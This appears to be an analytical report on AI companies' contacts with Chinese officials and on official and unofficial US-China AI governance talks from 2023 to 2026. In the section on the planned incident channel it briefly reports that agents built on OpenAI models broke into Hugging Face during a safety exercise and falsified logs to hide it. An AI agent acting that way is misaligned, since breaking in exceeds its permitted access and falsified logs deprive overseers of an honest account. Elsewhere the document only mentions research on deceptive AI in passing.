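# AI Companies, Chinese Officials and International AI Governance

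## Official talks, unofficial talks and company channels to Beijing

The world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from the United States and China. Private companies do most of the development in both countries, which gives them an unusual role in relations between the two states. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have much of the technical knowledge that officials would need to write shared rules on AI risk. The American chip designer Nvidia sells processors that Chinese developers want and that Washington restricts through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or persons. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, compete with the American firms and work under Chinese regulators.

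Many of these companies deal with governments in ways that go well beyond obeying the law. Their executives attend state dinners, negotiate market access (permission to sell, operate or invest in a country), sign international pledges and send staff to unofficial talks with Chinese scholars. Whether any of this helps the two governments manage AI risk together depends first on the kind of contact and on what the governments have already settled without the companies.

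### Tracks and private diplomacy

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between government representatives, the only people who can commit a state. Track 2 talks are between non-officials, who often take part with their governments' knowledge and may pass the results to officials afterwards. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join non-officials, usually in a personal capacity, so that they can explore an idea without committing their government to it. Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks normally have a convener, which invites the participants and sets the rules. The meetings in Singapore and Geneva between AI companies and Chinese institutions are unofficial talks of this kind.

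These categories overlap in practice. UA.News' *China and US hold political dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing on 12 November 2026 about US-China relations in general. The American participants came from political parties, business and strategic circles, and the Chinese participants came from government bodies, local authorities, think tanks and universities. Speakers included Liu Haixing, head of the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Track 1.5 is the closest label, although only the Chinese side seems to have included officials, and Liu holds a party post rather than a ministry post.

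Private diplomacy is contact by a company or other non-state body with a foreign government, or with people who report to that government, that aims to affect relations or rules between states. Unlike a track, which describes a meeting, the term describes what one participant is doing. An executive can therefore practise it in a Track 1.5 workshop or in a minister's office with no convener. "Private" refers to the speaker's status, not to secrecy, so a public speech can qualify.

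Private diplomacy differs from lobbying, commerce and technical standards work in who speaks, for whom, to whom and for what purpose. An American developer that presses Congress for tighter chip controls is lobbying because it is addressing its own government, even though its efforts may greatly change relations with China. A chip maker that sells to a Chinese customer under licence is engaged in commerce because it wants revenue, but it moves into diplomacy if it starts bargaining with officials over the trade rules. Engineers who work on technical standards mostly want products to work together or tests to give comparable results. Their work approaches diplomacy only when a standard would determine what one government may demand of another country's models.

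Purpose is the hardest of the four to observe, because companies rarely announce it and a single meeting can serve two purposes. The most reliable evidence is what the company asked for.

### Who counts as a Chinese official

The third test, "to whom", is hard to apply in China because many of the Chinese participants in AI dialogues work for state-backed universities, academies and think tanks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of both governments' AI bureaucracies, gives several examples. Xue Lan is the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The institute's honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister. Zeng Yi runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which sits under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The foreign ministry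 relies heavily on such experts because it has few of its own.

None of them holds formal negotiating authority. Someone in such a post may offer a scholar's opinion one day and brief a ministry the next, and a foreign guest often cannot tell which role the person is playing. A state salary alone is weak evidence of an official role, since the state pays most Chinese academics. A contact counts as private diplomacy if some part of the government expects a report of what the visitor said.

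Formal rank can also overstate influence. Asia Society points out that the ministries that send negotiators cannot direct China's military, security and economic-planning bodies, while some of the people with most influence over Xi Jinping's view of AI rarely meet foreigners. The line between official and unofficial roles can be blurred in the United States too. David Sacks, an investor, served as White House AI "czar" as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days.

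The table applies the four tests to six typical cases. A recent model for the last case came in September 2026, when the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they asked governments to write shared rules.

| Case | Who speaks, and for whom | To whom | To what end | Classification |
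|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive attends a summit dinner | An executive, for the company | Leaders and ministers of both countries | Goodwill and access | No track; private diplomacy only if the talk turns to rules or relations between the states |
| A chip maker negotiates to sell in China | Executives, for the company | US licensing officials, Chinese ministries, Chinese buyers | Revenue | Lobbying in Washington and selling to buyers; private diplomacy where it bargains with Chinese officials over trade rules |
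| A think tank holds a workshop | Researchers and company staff, usually for themselves | Chinese scholars, sometimes officials | A shared view of a risk, or a draft proposal | Track 2, or Track 1.5 if officials join |
| A Chinese safety group visits American laboratories | Its staff, for the group | Company researchers | Comparing methods | Research exchange or Track 2; private diplomacy if the group also presses US officials |
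| A company signs an international pledge | The company, for itself | Sponsoring governments and the public | A promise about its own conduct | No track; private diplomacy only in bargaining over a text meant to shape rules between states |
| A chief executive speaks at the UN | An executive, for the company | Member states, China among them | Rules between governments | No track; private diplomacy in public |

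### The government bodies on each side

A company that wants to influence official talks has to know which office controls what, and neither government makes that easy to find out. The second table draws mainly on Asia Society, and also on Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* for the agencies that attended the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024.

| Body | What it controls | Part in US-China AI talks |
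|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's stance in international AI talks, without power over domestic agencies | Led in Geneva |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and other trade tools | Announced the September 2026 talks |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Supporting role in Geneva |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy | Supporting role in Geneva |
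| Cyberspace Administration of China | Online content, data and algorithms; the registration that generative AI services need | Supporting role in Geneva |
| CnAISDA | Nothing by law; it is a network of institutions | Possible source of technical experts |
| **United States** | | |
| Treasury | Finance; by the president's choice, trade talks with China | Leads since 2026 |
| Department of Commerce | Export controls, standards and measurement | Houses the testing centre CAISI |
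| State Department | Diplomacy, including arms control | Joint lead in Geneva |
| National Security Council | Coordination of security policy in the White House | Joint lead in Geneva |

Other government bodies are also involved. In China, the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment in computing, two ministries handle policing and state security, and the armed forces follow commercial AI through their own channel. In Washington, the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director both want a say over frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

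The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network that foreigners easily mistake for a government agency. Its founders unveiled it in February 2025, around the Paris AI Action Summit, with backing from Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Its members include the Tsinghua institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CCID, a think tank attached to the industry ministry. The network itself tests no models, though several members do. The Beijing Academy is on the Entity List, the US register of organisations subject to special export restrictions, so its presence at a joint technical meeting would be legally awkward.

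The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release. Its political support is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because of his earlier work for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month created a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, with up to 30 days of access before release, but companies may decline to take part.

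Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap": the people who can evaluate a frontier model are not the people with the power to act on the findings. It says this gap limits what talks can achieve, and it accepts that distrust and rivalry remain fundamental. The deepest expertise is in small teams inside the companies' laboratories, so any agreement that depends on what a model can do will need some way for those laboratories to contribute.

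### The official record, 2023 to 2025

The Los Angeles Times dates the first high-level US-China talks on the dangers of AI to the 2023 meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister seemed to want an emergency channel, and the two sides authorised diplomats to work on one.

American and Chinese diplomats met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, takes China's choice of department as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting chiefly as a way to steady the wider relationship. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not agree on any project.

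Accounts of the mood differ. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concern about runaway AI as academic and moved quickly to export controls, which it regarded as an attempt to hold China back. The official summaries were warmer, with the American one calling the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese one using similar language. Both also record that the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and that the Chinese objected to restrictions on their AI industry. The accounts are compatible, since the meeting was polite but each side focused on a subject the other wanted to avoid.

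American participants still disagree about the Chinese attitude. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese leaders sincerely found extreme risks abstract, because their policy was to spread AI through industry rather than race for a general human-level system. He also thinks they tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts China's professed lack of interest in such a system. He thinks China trails because it is short of computing power, not because it is less ambitious. Unofficial scientific exchange might change minds if Sullivan is right, but it cannot change China's position in the race, which is the obstacle on Remler's account.

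The one concrete result of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, when the two presidents affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. News reports often overstate this commitment. The Los Angeles Times, for instance, describes a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be much broader. An AI system could still sort warning data or recommend options under the published wording, as long as a person makes the decision. The statement also has no provision for verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping its commitment.

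The channel then lapsed. Asia Society mainly blames staffing: generalist diplomats ran the Geneva talks, and no technical institution had a stake in continuing them after the change of president. Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks but found little interest. Later events fit Sullivan's account better as an explanation of why talks stop and start, since both governments resumed them in 2026 even though there was still no technical institution with a stake in them. Staffing may matter more to whether talks produce results.

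### The revival of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model strikingly good at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the model had prompted quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

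The White House made no matching announcement. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to set them "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practice, partly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported in July on plans for an AI dialogue linked to Xi's return visit in September.

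Bessent held formal talks in New York on 20 September with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles China's trade negotiations with the United States. Twelve days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

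At New York Bessent proposed a notification mechanism, an agreed channel through which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident. In his version it would cover incidents that threaten national security. now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* relays his examples of the risks that he wanted the two sides to define together, runaway AI agents and non-state actors among them. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself.)

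The Chinese account gave far less detail. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, gives AI a single sentence after several on trade. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* noted that China had not publicly endorsed the mechanism at that stage. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue between the countries, which is true only if the earlier talks in Geneva are excluded.

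Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. Late the next day, the White House said in a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), that the countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to establish a channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and in these documents the term is not limited to systems beyond human ability.) In its public reply, China welcomed dialogue in general terms, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

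The proposal had thus become an agreement to build a channel, but its design was undecided. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collects expert views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and appoint technical staff to run the channel. He thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. There is a precedent from July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging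 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests physical or economic harm as a trigger, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates research accidents from deliberate attacks and would send anything involving nuclear command straight to the two leaders.

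In Triolo's sequence, the first warning of a research accident would come from a company. Had the channel existed in July, the US government could have told China only as much about the agents as it had learned from OpenAI. Analysts told The Straits Times that the lack of private-sector involvement was one of the plan's weaknesses. Bessent holds the companies responsible. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said that laboratories could slow their research at any time.

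Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks, but in 2026 the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier run them alongside negotiations on tariffs and rare earths. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the AI discussions. But the same small group of people handles both subjects, which makes it easier for either side to trade progress on one for concessions on the other. It also gives chip companies a reason to follow a dialogue that is nominally about safety.

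### What the two sides have agreed since September

On 10 November Bessent described plans for exchanges on testing advanced models before release, on preserving human control and on a direct line for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the line was working.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The most specific news came from Bessent the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the leaders want people involved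 in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being. The first commitment would cover individual weapons, most of which the second might leave out.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the understanding into a written statement, so there is no text to settle which he meant. In Xinhua's version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reproduces, Xi urges the two countries to keep AI "under human control" but does not mention military decisions. The Shenzhen understanding is for now an American official's report of a conversation, which makes it weaker than the Lima statement of 2024, which the White House published.

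UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue and described the preparations as part of the two countries' trade consultations. It is unconfirmed whether the round took place.

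## Unofficial meetings between AI companies and Chinese institutions

The American and Chinese governments held no dialogue on AI risk between May 2024 and 2026, when they revived it, but people outside government kept meeting. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites a count of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. Staff of AI companies have joined some of the unofficial talks, usually as researchers or policy specialists. The talks vary widely in who attends and how much they publish, but follow a similar routine.

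### How an unofficial meeting works

An unofficial dialogue starts with a convener that both sides accept. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works particularly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the Geneva talks of 2023. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, convened the Singapore meeting of 2026. Other dialogues have one American and one Chinese convener. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of a digital economy dialogue in Beijing.

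The convener looks for people who understand the subject and can get a hearing from officials. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026) lists the delegates to the Beijing round. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led eight Americans, including the consultant Paul Triolo and an executive of a technology trade association. None of them worked for a developer of frontier models. The Chinese delegates included Xiao Qian of Tsinghua and the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association. Xiao also represents Tsinghua in the dialogue with Brookings, and a few other people from Tsinghua take part in more than one series. Meeting the same people repeatedly makes conversation easier, but it also means that Americans learn about Chinese thinking from a small and rather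 outward-looking group.

Participants then agree on what they may repeat. The Beijing talks were off the record, and Carnegie's rules in Singapore barred people from attributing what they heard. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, explained the reason for such rules before a Track 2 meeting in Thailand in May 2024. He told Vincent (2024), in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, that the whole point was to let countries speak candidly when they might not be able to do so officially. But outsiders can rarely check an account of such a meeting.

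Governments often know about the talks in advance without taking responsibility for them. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says that governments keep "total deniability in the outcomes" and can pick up an idea or walk away from it. The benefit he describes in Track 2 talks is time, rather than better access than official talks provide. Serving officials cannot hold 100 hours of discussion or write a 50-page study on every question.

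The agenda has to be useful without giving away secrets, and export law further limits what company staff can discuss. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that talks on advanced AI could cause proliferation, by spreading knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities, or could accidentally reveal what a country's systems can do. Much of the safer work concerns vocabulary. The Beijing delegates noted that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and that it does not match what Americans mean by AI security, which centres on weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control.

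The results of these meetings reach officials through papers, briefings and the participants' own contacts. The Beijing delegates addressed written recommendations to both governments. They asked for official talks on AI safety, focused on test methods that would work across both countries. They also asked the governments to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a dialogue on loss of control, free of pressure from the wider relationship between the two countries. They also recommended including AI companies in the dialogues, because governments talking only to each other could lose touch with the industry.

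Some of these proposals resemble later official plans, such as Bessent's for exchanges on testing models before release. Xiao Qian called in May 2026 for a way to communicate about AI incidents, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, and Bessent proposed a notification mechanism four months later. But the idea of an emergency channel dates from 2023, and officials said alarm over Mythos had revived it. The unofficial talks may have kept proposals ready for use rather than caused governments to adopt them.

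It is hard to tell how much the Brookings dialogue contributed to the official Geneva talks of May 2024. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for them. Ryan Hass, who helps to run the dialogue, calls the Geneva talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. If the dialogue did help prepare for the talks, it did not give the two sides a shared understanding of what they would discuss.

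People who join unofficial talks may also be too hopeful about official ones. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety to rate 12 possible topics for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials put the chance of a productive dialogue above 50% for only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic on nearly everything. With only 13 respondents, drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, the survey can't show which group is right. Each group may be describing the Chinese counterparts it knows, since the former officials dealt with diplomats acting under instructions and Track 2 participants mostly meet experts who chose to attend.

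### Geneva, July and October 2023

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that staff of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. These talks were separate from the official ones held there in May 2024. The companies sent scientists and policy experts. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions.

ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, all major Chinese AI companies, did not take part in the discussions. Google DeepMind received a briefing on them but did not attend. One attendee argued that the world could not set standards for AI safety "without agreement between this set of actors", but the group did not include the companies that would have to apply any such standard in China.

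Salman Shaikh, the convener's chief executive, confirmed on the record that his group had brought American and Chinese participants together. He hoped that recognising shared risks would lead to joint scientific work and eventually to global standards. Anonymous sources provided the dates, the names of the companies and the list of absentees. A single negotiator, also anonymous, said that the White House and officials in Britain and China knew about the meetings beforehand. The three companies declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy in London expressed only general support for talks on AI governance. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* repeats the Financial Times findings, so it is not a second source.

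According to participants, the talks produced policy proposals that "fed into discussions around" the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November. This modest claim is hard to test. The first Geneva meeting took place in the same month as the Security Council's, which left little time to influence it, and several other groups were trying to shape the British summit. The Financial Times identifies no proposal from Geneva that either gathering adopted.

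The more definite result was a plan to hold more meetings. The negotiator said these would cover technical ways to align AI systems with each society's laws, norms and values. That wording suited both sides because it let each country keep its own values. It also moved the subject away from extreme risks, where a common standard would matter most.

### The scientists' dialogues

Chinese company staff did take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began that same October. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, convened the first meeting near Oxford with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, takes no money from AI companies' laboratories.

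IDAIS publishes its statements and their signatories, so it is far easier to assess than the Geneva talks. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' page, lists three people from Chinese companies among the signatories at Beijing in March 2024: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed at Venice that September. ByteDance had stayed away from the Geneva talks five months before Li signed in Beijing. Its staff probably found it easier to join a scientific meeting in China, hosted by a Chinese academy, than foreign-mediated talks.

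The Beijing statement is also more specific than anything known from Geneva. It calls for a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. According to AI Safety in China, the statement had 24 signatories, including British government officials, so by the usual definitions the meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2.

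On the second day the scientists took the statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers write that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but they do not name the officials or report any promises. The scientists did much the same in Shanghai in July 2025, after a meeting on AI systems that deceive their developers. They asked for compulsory safety checks on advanced models and for red lines that outsiders could verify.

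The most recent dialogue, in London in 2026, turned to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the scientists' warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. Bessent had already named a similar danger as a reason for official talks, so the scientists were mostly reinforcing an existing official concern.

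There is better evidence that international meetings changed the standing of AI safety inside China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It argues that prominent Chinese figures made AI safety a legitimate candidate for policy priority, though one ranked below economic growth, by attending forums such as the 2023 British summit. CnAISDA, the Chinese network of safety institutions, grew out of this process. On this account, foreign recognition helped people who were already arguing for AI safety in China. The argument covers international forums and statements in general, so only part of the credit can go to IDAIS, and Carnegie has an interest in the conclusion because it convenes such dialogues.

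Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation to the 2024 talks, told WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that a body of Chinese researchers now takes AI's risks more seriously and that China's leaders speak about them a little more openly. Center did not credit unofficial talks with the change. Center also did not assume that greater concern would lead to cooperation, since Beijing might prefer to sell its models around the world while Americans argue over whether to slow down.

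The signatures did not commit the companies to anything. IDAIS lists its signatories as individuals with their affiliations, so a chief scientist's support for a ban on self-improving systems does not oblige their employer to stop building them.

### Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research executive, has also held exchanges with Chinese counterparts from Tsinghua and major AI companies, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2026. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* summarises the report. Participants said they had discussed the safety of frontier models, technical guardrails and strategic stability, a term from nuclear policy for conditions in which neither side has reason to strike first. The summary does not name the companies.

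Mundie wrote a book on AI, *Genesis*, with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Kissinger died in November 2023, before it came out. Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) describes the book's treatment of global competition over AI. The book shows that the three men shared an interest in the subject, but it does not establish that all three built the channel to China. Digital Watch mentions only Mundie.

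Mundie's exchanges differed from the Geneva talks in who represented industry. Serving company staff seem to have come from the Chinese side, while the American link to industry was Mundie, a former executive who could explain how people at a laboratory think but could not make promises on its behalf. Officials, including Vice Finance Minister Liao Min on the Chinese side, were exploring government talks at the same time. Digital Watch describes the private exchanges as running in parallel with these efforts and attributes no decision to them.

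Executives with large businesses in China can sometimes reach its leaders directly. On 13 October 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang met the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, which Tim Cook of Apple chairs. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making group. They discussed the development and governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Ding welcomed the members' support for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new international body, and the members said they were committed to the Chinese market. The published account contains no disagreement or technical detail, both of which are easier to raise in private meetings between experts.

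### Singapore and the request for Mythos

In April 2026 Carnegie brought American and Chinese experts together in Singapore. Many sessions covered how each country regulates AI at home. Outside the formal sessions, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff and pressed the company to change its position and give Beijing access to Mythos. Anthropic refused. It was then limiting the model to the US government and more than 40 organisations, which could use it for defence.

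The New York Times reported the refusal in May, as Semafor noted at the time. The fullest account is La Nación's Spanish-language article *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*. Officials on the White House's National Security Council were alarmed when they learned of the approach. Some members of the administration took it as another sign that Beijing would try every available way to get access to the most powerful American model.

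Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie scholar who organised the meeting, defended such dialogues on the record but would not discuss the conversations there. Anthropic declined to discuss the request, and a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said he was not familiar with it. All the information about the request, the refusal and the alarm comes from unnamed people who had been briefed on the conversations. The account does not identify the think tank or its representative.

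It is unclear who was behind the request. It was not a formal demand from the Chinese government, but American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved and directed it, though they gave no public evidence. A Chinese expert could have had enough reason to ask without instructions. Chinese officials were openly arguing that they needed models like Mythos to find flaws in their own critical infrastructure, and former US officials said American intelligence agencies hoped to use Mythos to enter sensitive Chinese networks. Beijing remained worried about the model after the request was refused.

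Supporters of unofficial talks often describe them as harmless because no participant can commit a government. Much of what happened in Singapore fits that description. A person without formal authority made a request, a company turned it down, and neither government had to answer for the exchange. If the request had come through the embassy, Washington would have had to reply officially, and a refusal would have been a diplomatic event. There is no report that Anthropic staff revealed anything sensitive. Trump and Xi agreed the next month to start a government dialogue on AI, so the approach did not prevent official talks either. Bessent ranked the planned talks among the three most important achievements of the Beijing visit.

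The alarm in Washington still did harm. Edelman counts deniability among the main strengths of Track 2, but it works only when the other government believes in it. American officials did not, and treated a think-tank representative as Beijing's messenger. Any official who hears that company staff will attend a similar meeting now has reason to wonder what the Chinese participants want from the staff. Word of a private conversation also reached the White House and then a newspaper, so a company that joins such talks has to assume that its own government may hear about them from somebody else.

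The request in Singapore also exposed a weakness in the usual precautions. Guest and Williams focus on choosing topics that participants can discuss without revealing sensitive information. That helps in a formal session but does little about a direct request in a corridor. In Singapore, the protection against proliferation was Anthropic's decision to refuse, which might have been harder for a different employee or a company with more business to lose in China.

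Official talks carry this danger too. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that an official channel with Beijing would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Each side has also used informal contact to ask the other to give up an advantage, and neither has agreed. La Nación reports that people in the industry have been trying to persuade China not to release its most powerful models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese officials remain sceptical.

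Unofficial meetings are therefore not always harmless, although the only harm reported from Singapore is suspicion. Giving Beijing access to Mythos would have been much more harmful, and no less so because the people in the room weren't officials.

### Concordia AI in San Francisco

Six months after Singapore, Chinese visitors went to the American laboratories. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance. It is not part of the government and does not build frontier models. It studies Chinese safety research and policy, explains them to foreigners, and hosts discussions between experts. Concordia counted the 12 dialogues that Kimmel cites. Western companies already knew the group, which had briefed Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on its earlier research.

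In October 2026, a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Politico reported the visit on 18 November, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) gives its main findings. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

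The participants in these discussions spoke on the record. Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees its international work, said the discussions covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns and possible international coordination to slow the development of ever more powerful systems. This record is better than the one for Geneva or Singapore, but it is the visitors' version, including their view of what the hosts wanted to know.

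According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Maxwell reports no answer to either question, and Concordia could not have given a binding one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently called on American laboratories to pace the frontier, which means deliberately slowing development so that safeguards can keep up. Washington and Beijing both rejected the idea, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, and the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's research on technology policy, thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress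 is the problem. If she is right, Concordia could truthfully have answered that China was concerned about AI risk but unlikely to slow development.

The question of what China would do if the United States agreed to slow down also depended on a decision that only the US government could make, and the government had already refused. OpenAI's researchers could learn from Concordia how Chinese experts might respond to such an offer, but nobody at the meeting could make it.

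## Chip sales and market access as a channel to Chinese leaders

The OpenAI staff who met Concordia's delegation had questions for China but no business there to protect. By contrast, the chief executives of companies that sell or manufacture in China meet ministers, and sometimes Xi himself, and nearly always need something from them. Chinese authorities decide whether a foreign firm may import a product, own a factory outright, send data abroad or offer an AI service to the public, and they can delay any of these approvals without explanation.

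In return, a company can offer investment, technology and a voice in Washington. Macias (2026), reporting for Fox News on Trump's May visit to Beijing, wrote that Xi wanted investment and continued access to American corporate power, while Trump was using market access as leverage. An executive on such a trip has their own request to make as a seller, but is also part of a bargain between governments.

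Executives and Chinese officials can discuss chip sales and market access without mentioning AI risk, and an executive has reasons to leave it out. Meetings with ministers are short, and it is awkward to warn that advanced AI could escape human control while asking to sell the processors that train it.

### Two approvals for one chip

The H200 is an Nvidia processor for training and running AI models. It is two generations behind the company's newest family, but Chinese chips do not yet match some of its abilities. The United States barred its export to China until December 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months against the ban, arguing that it could help Chinese competitors. According to JD Supra (2026), Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and its rival AMD could sell the similar MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government.

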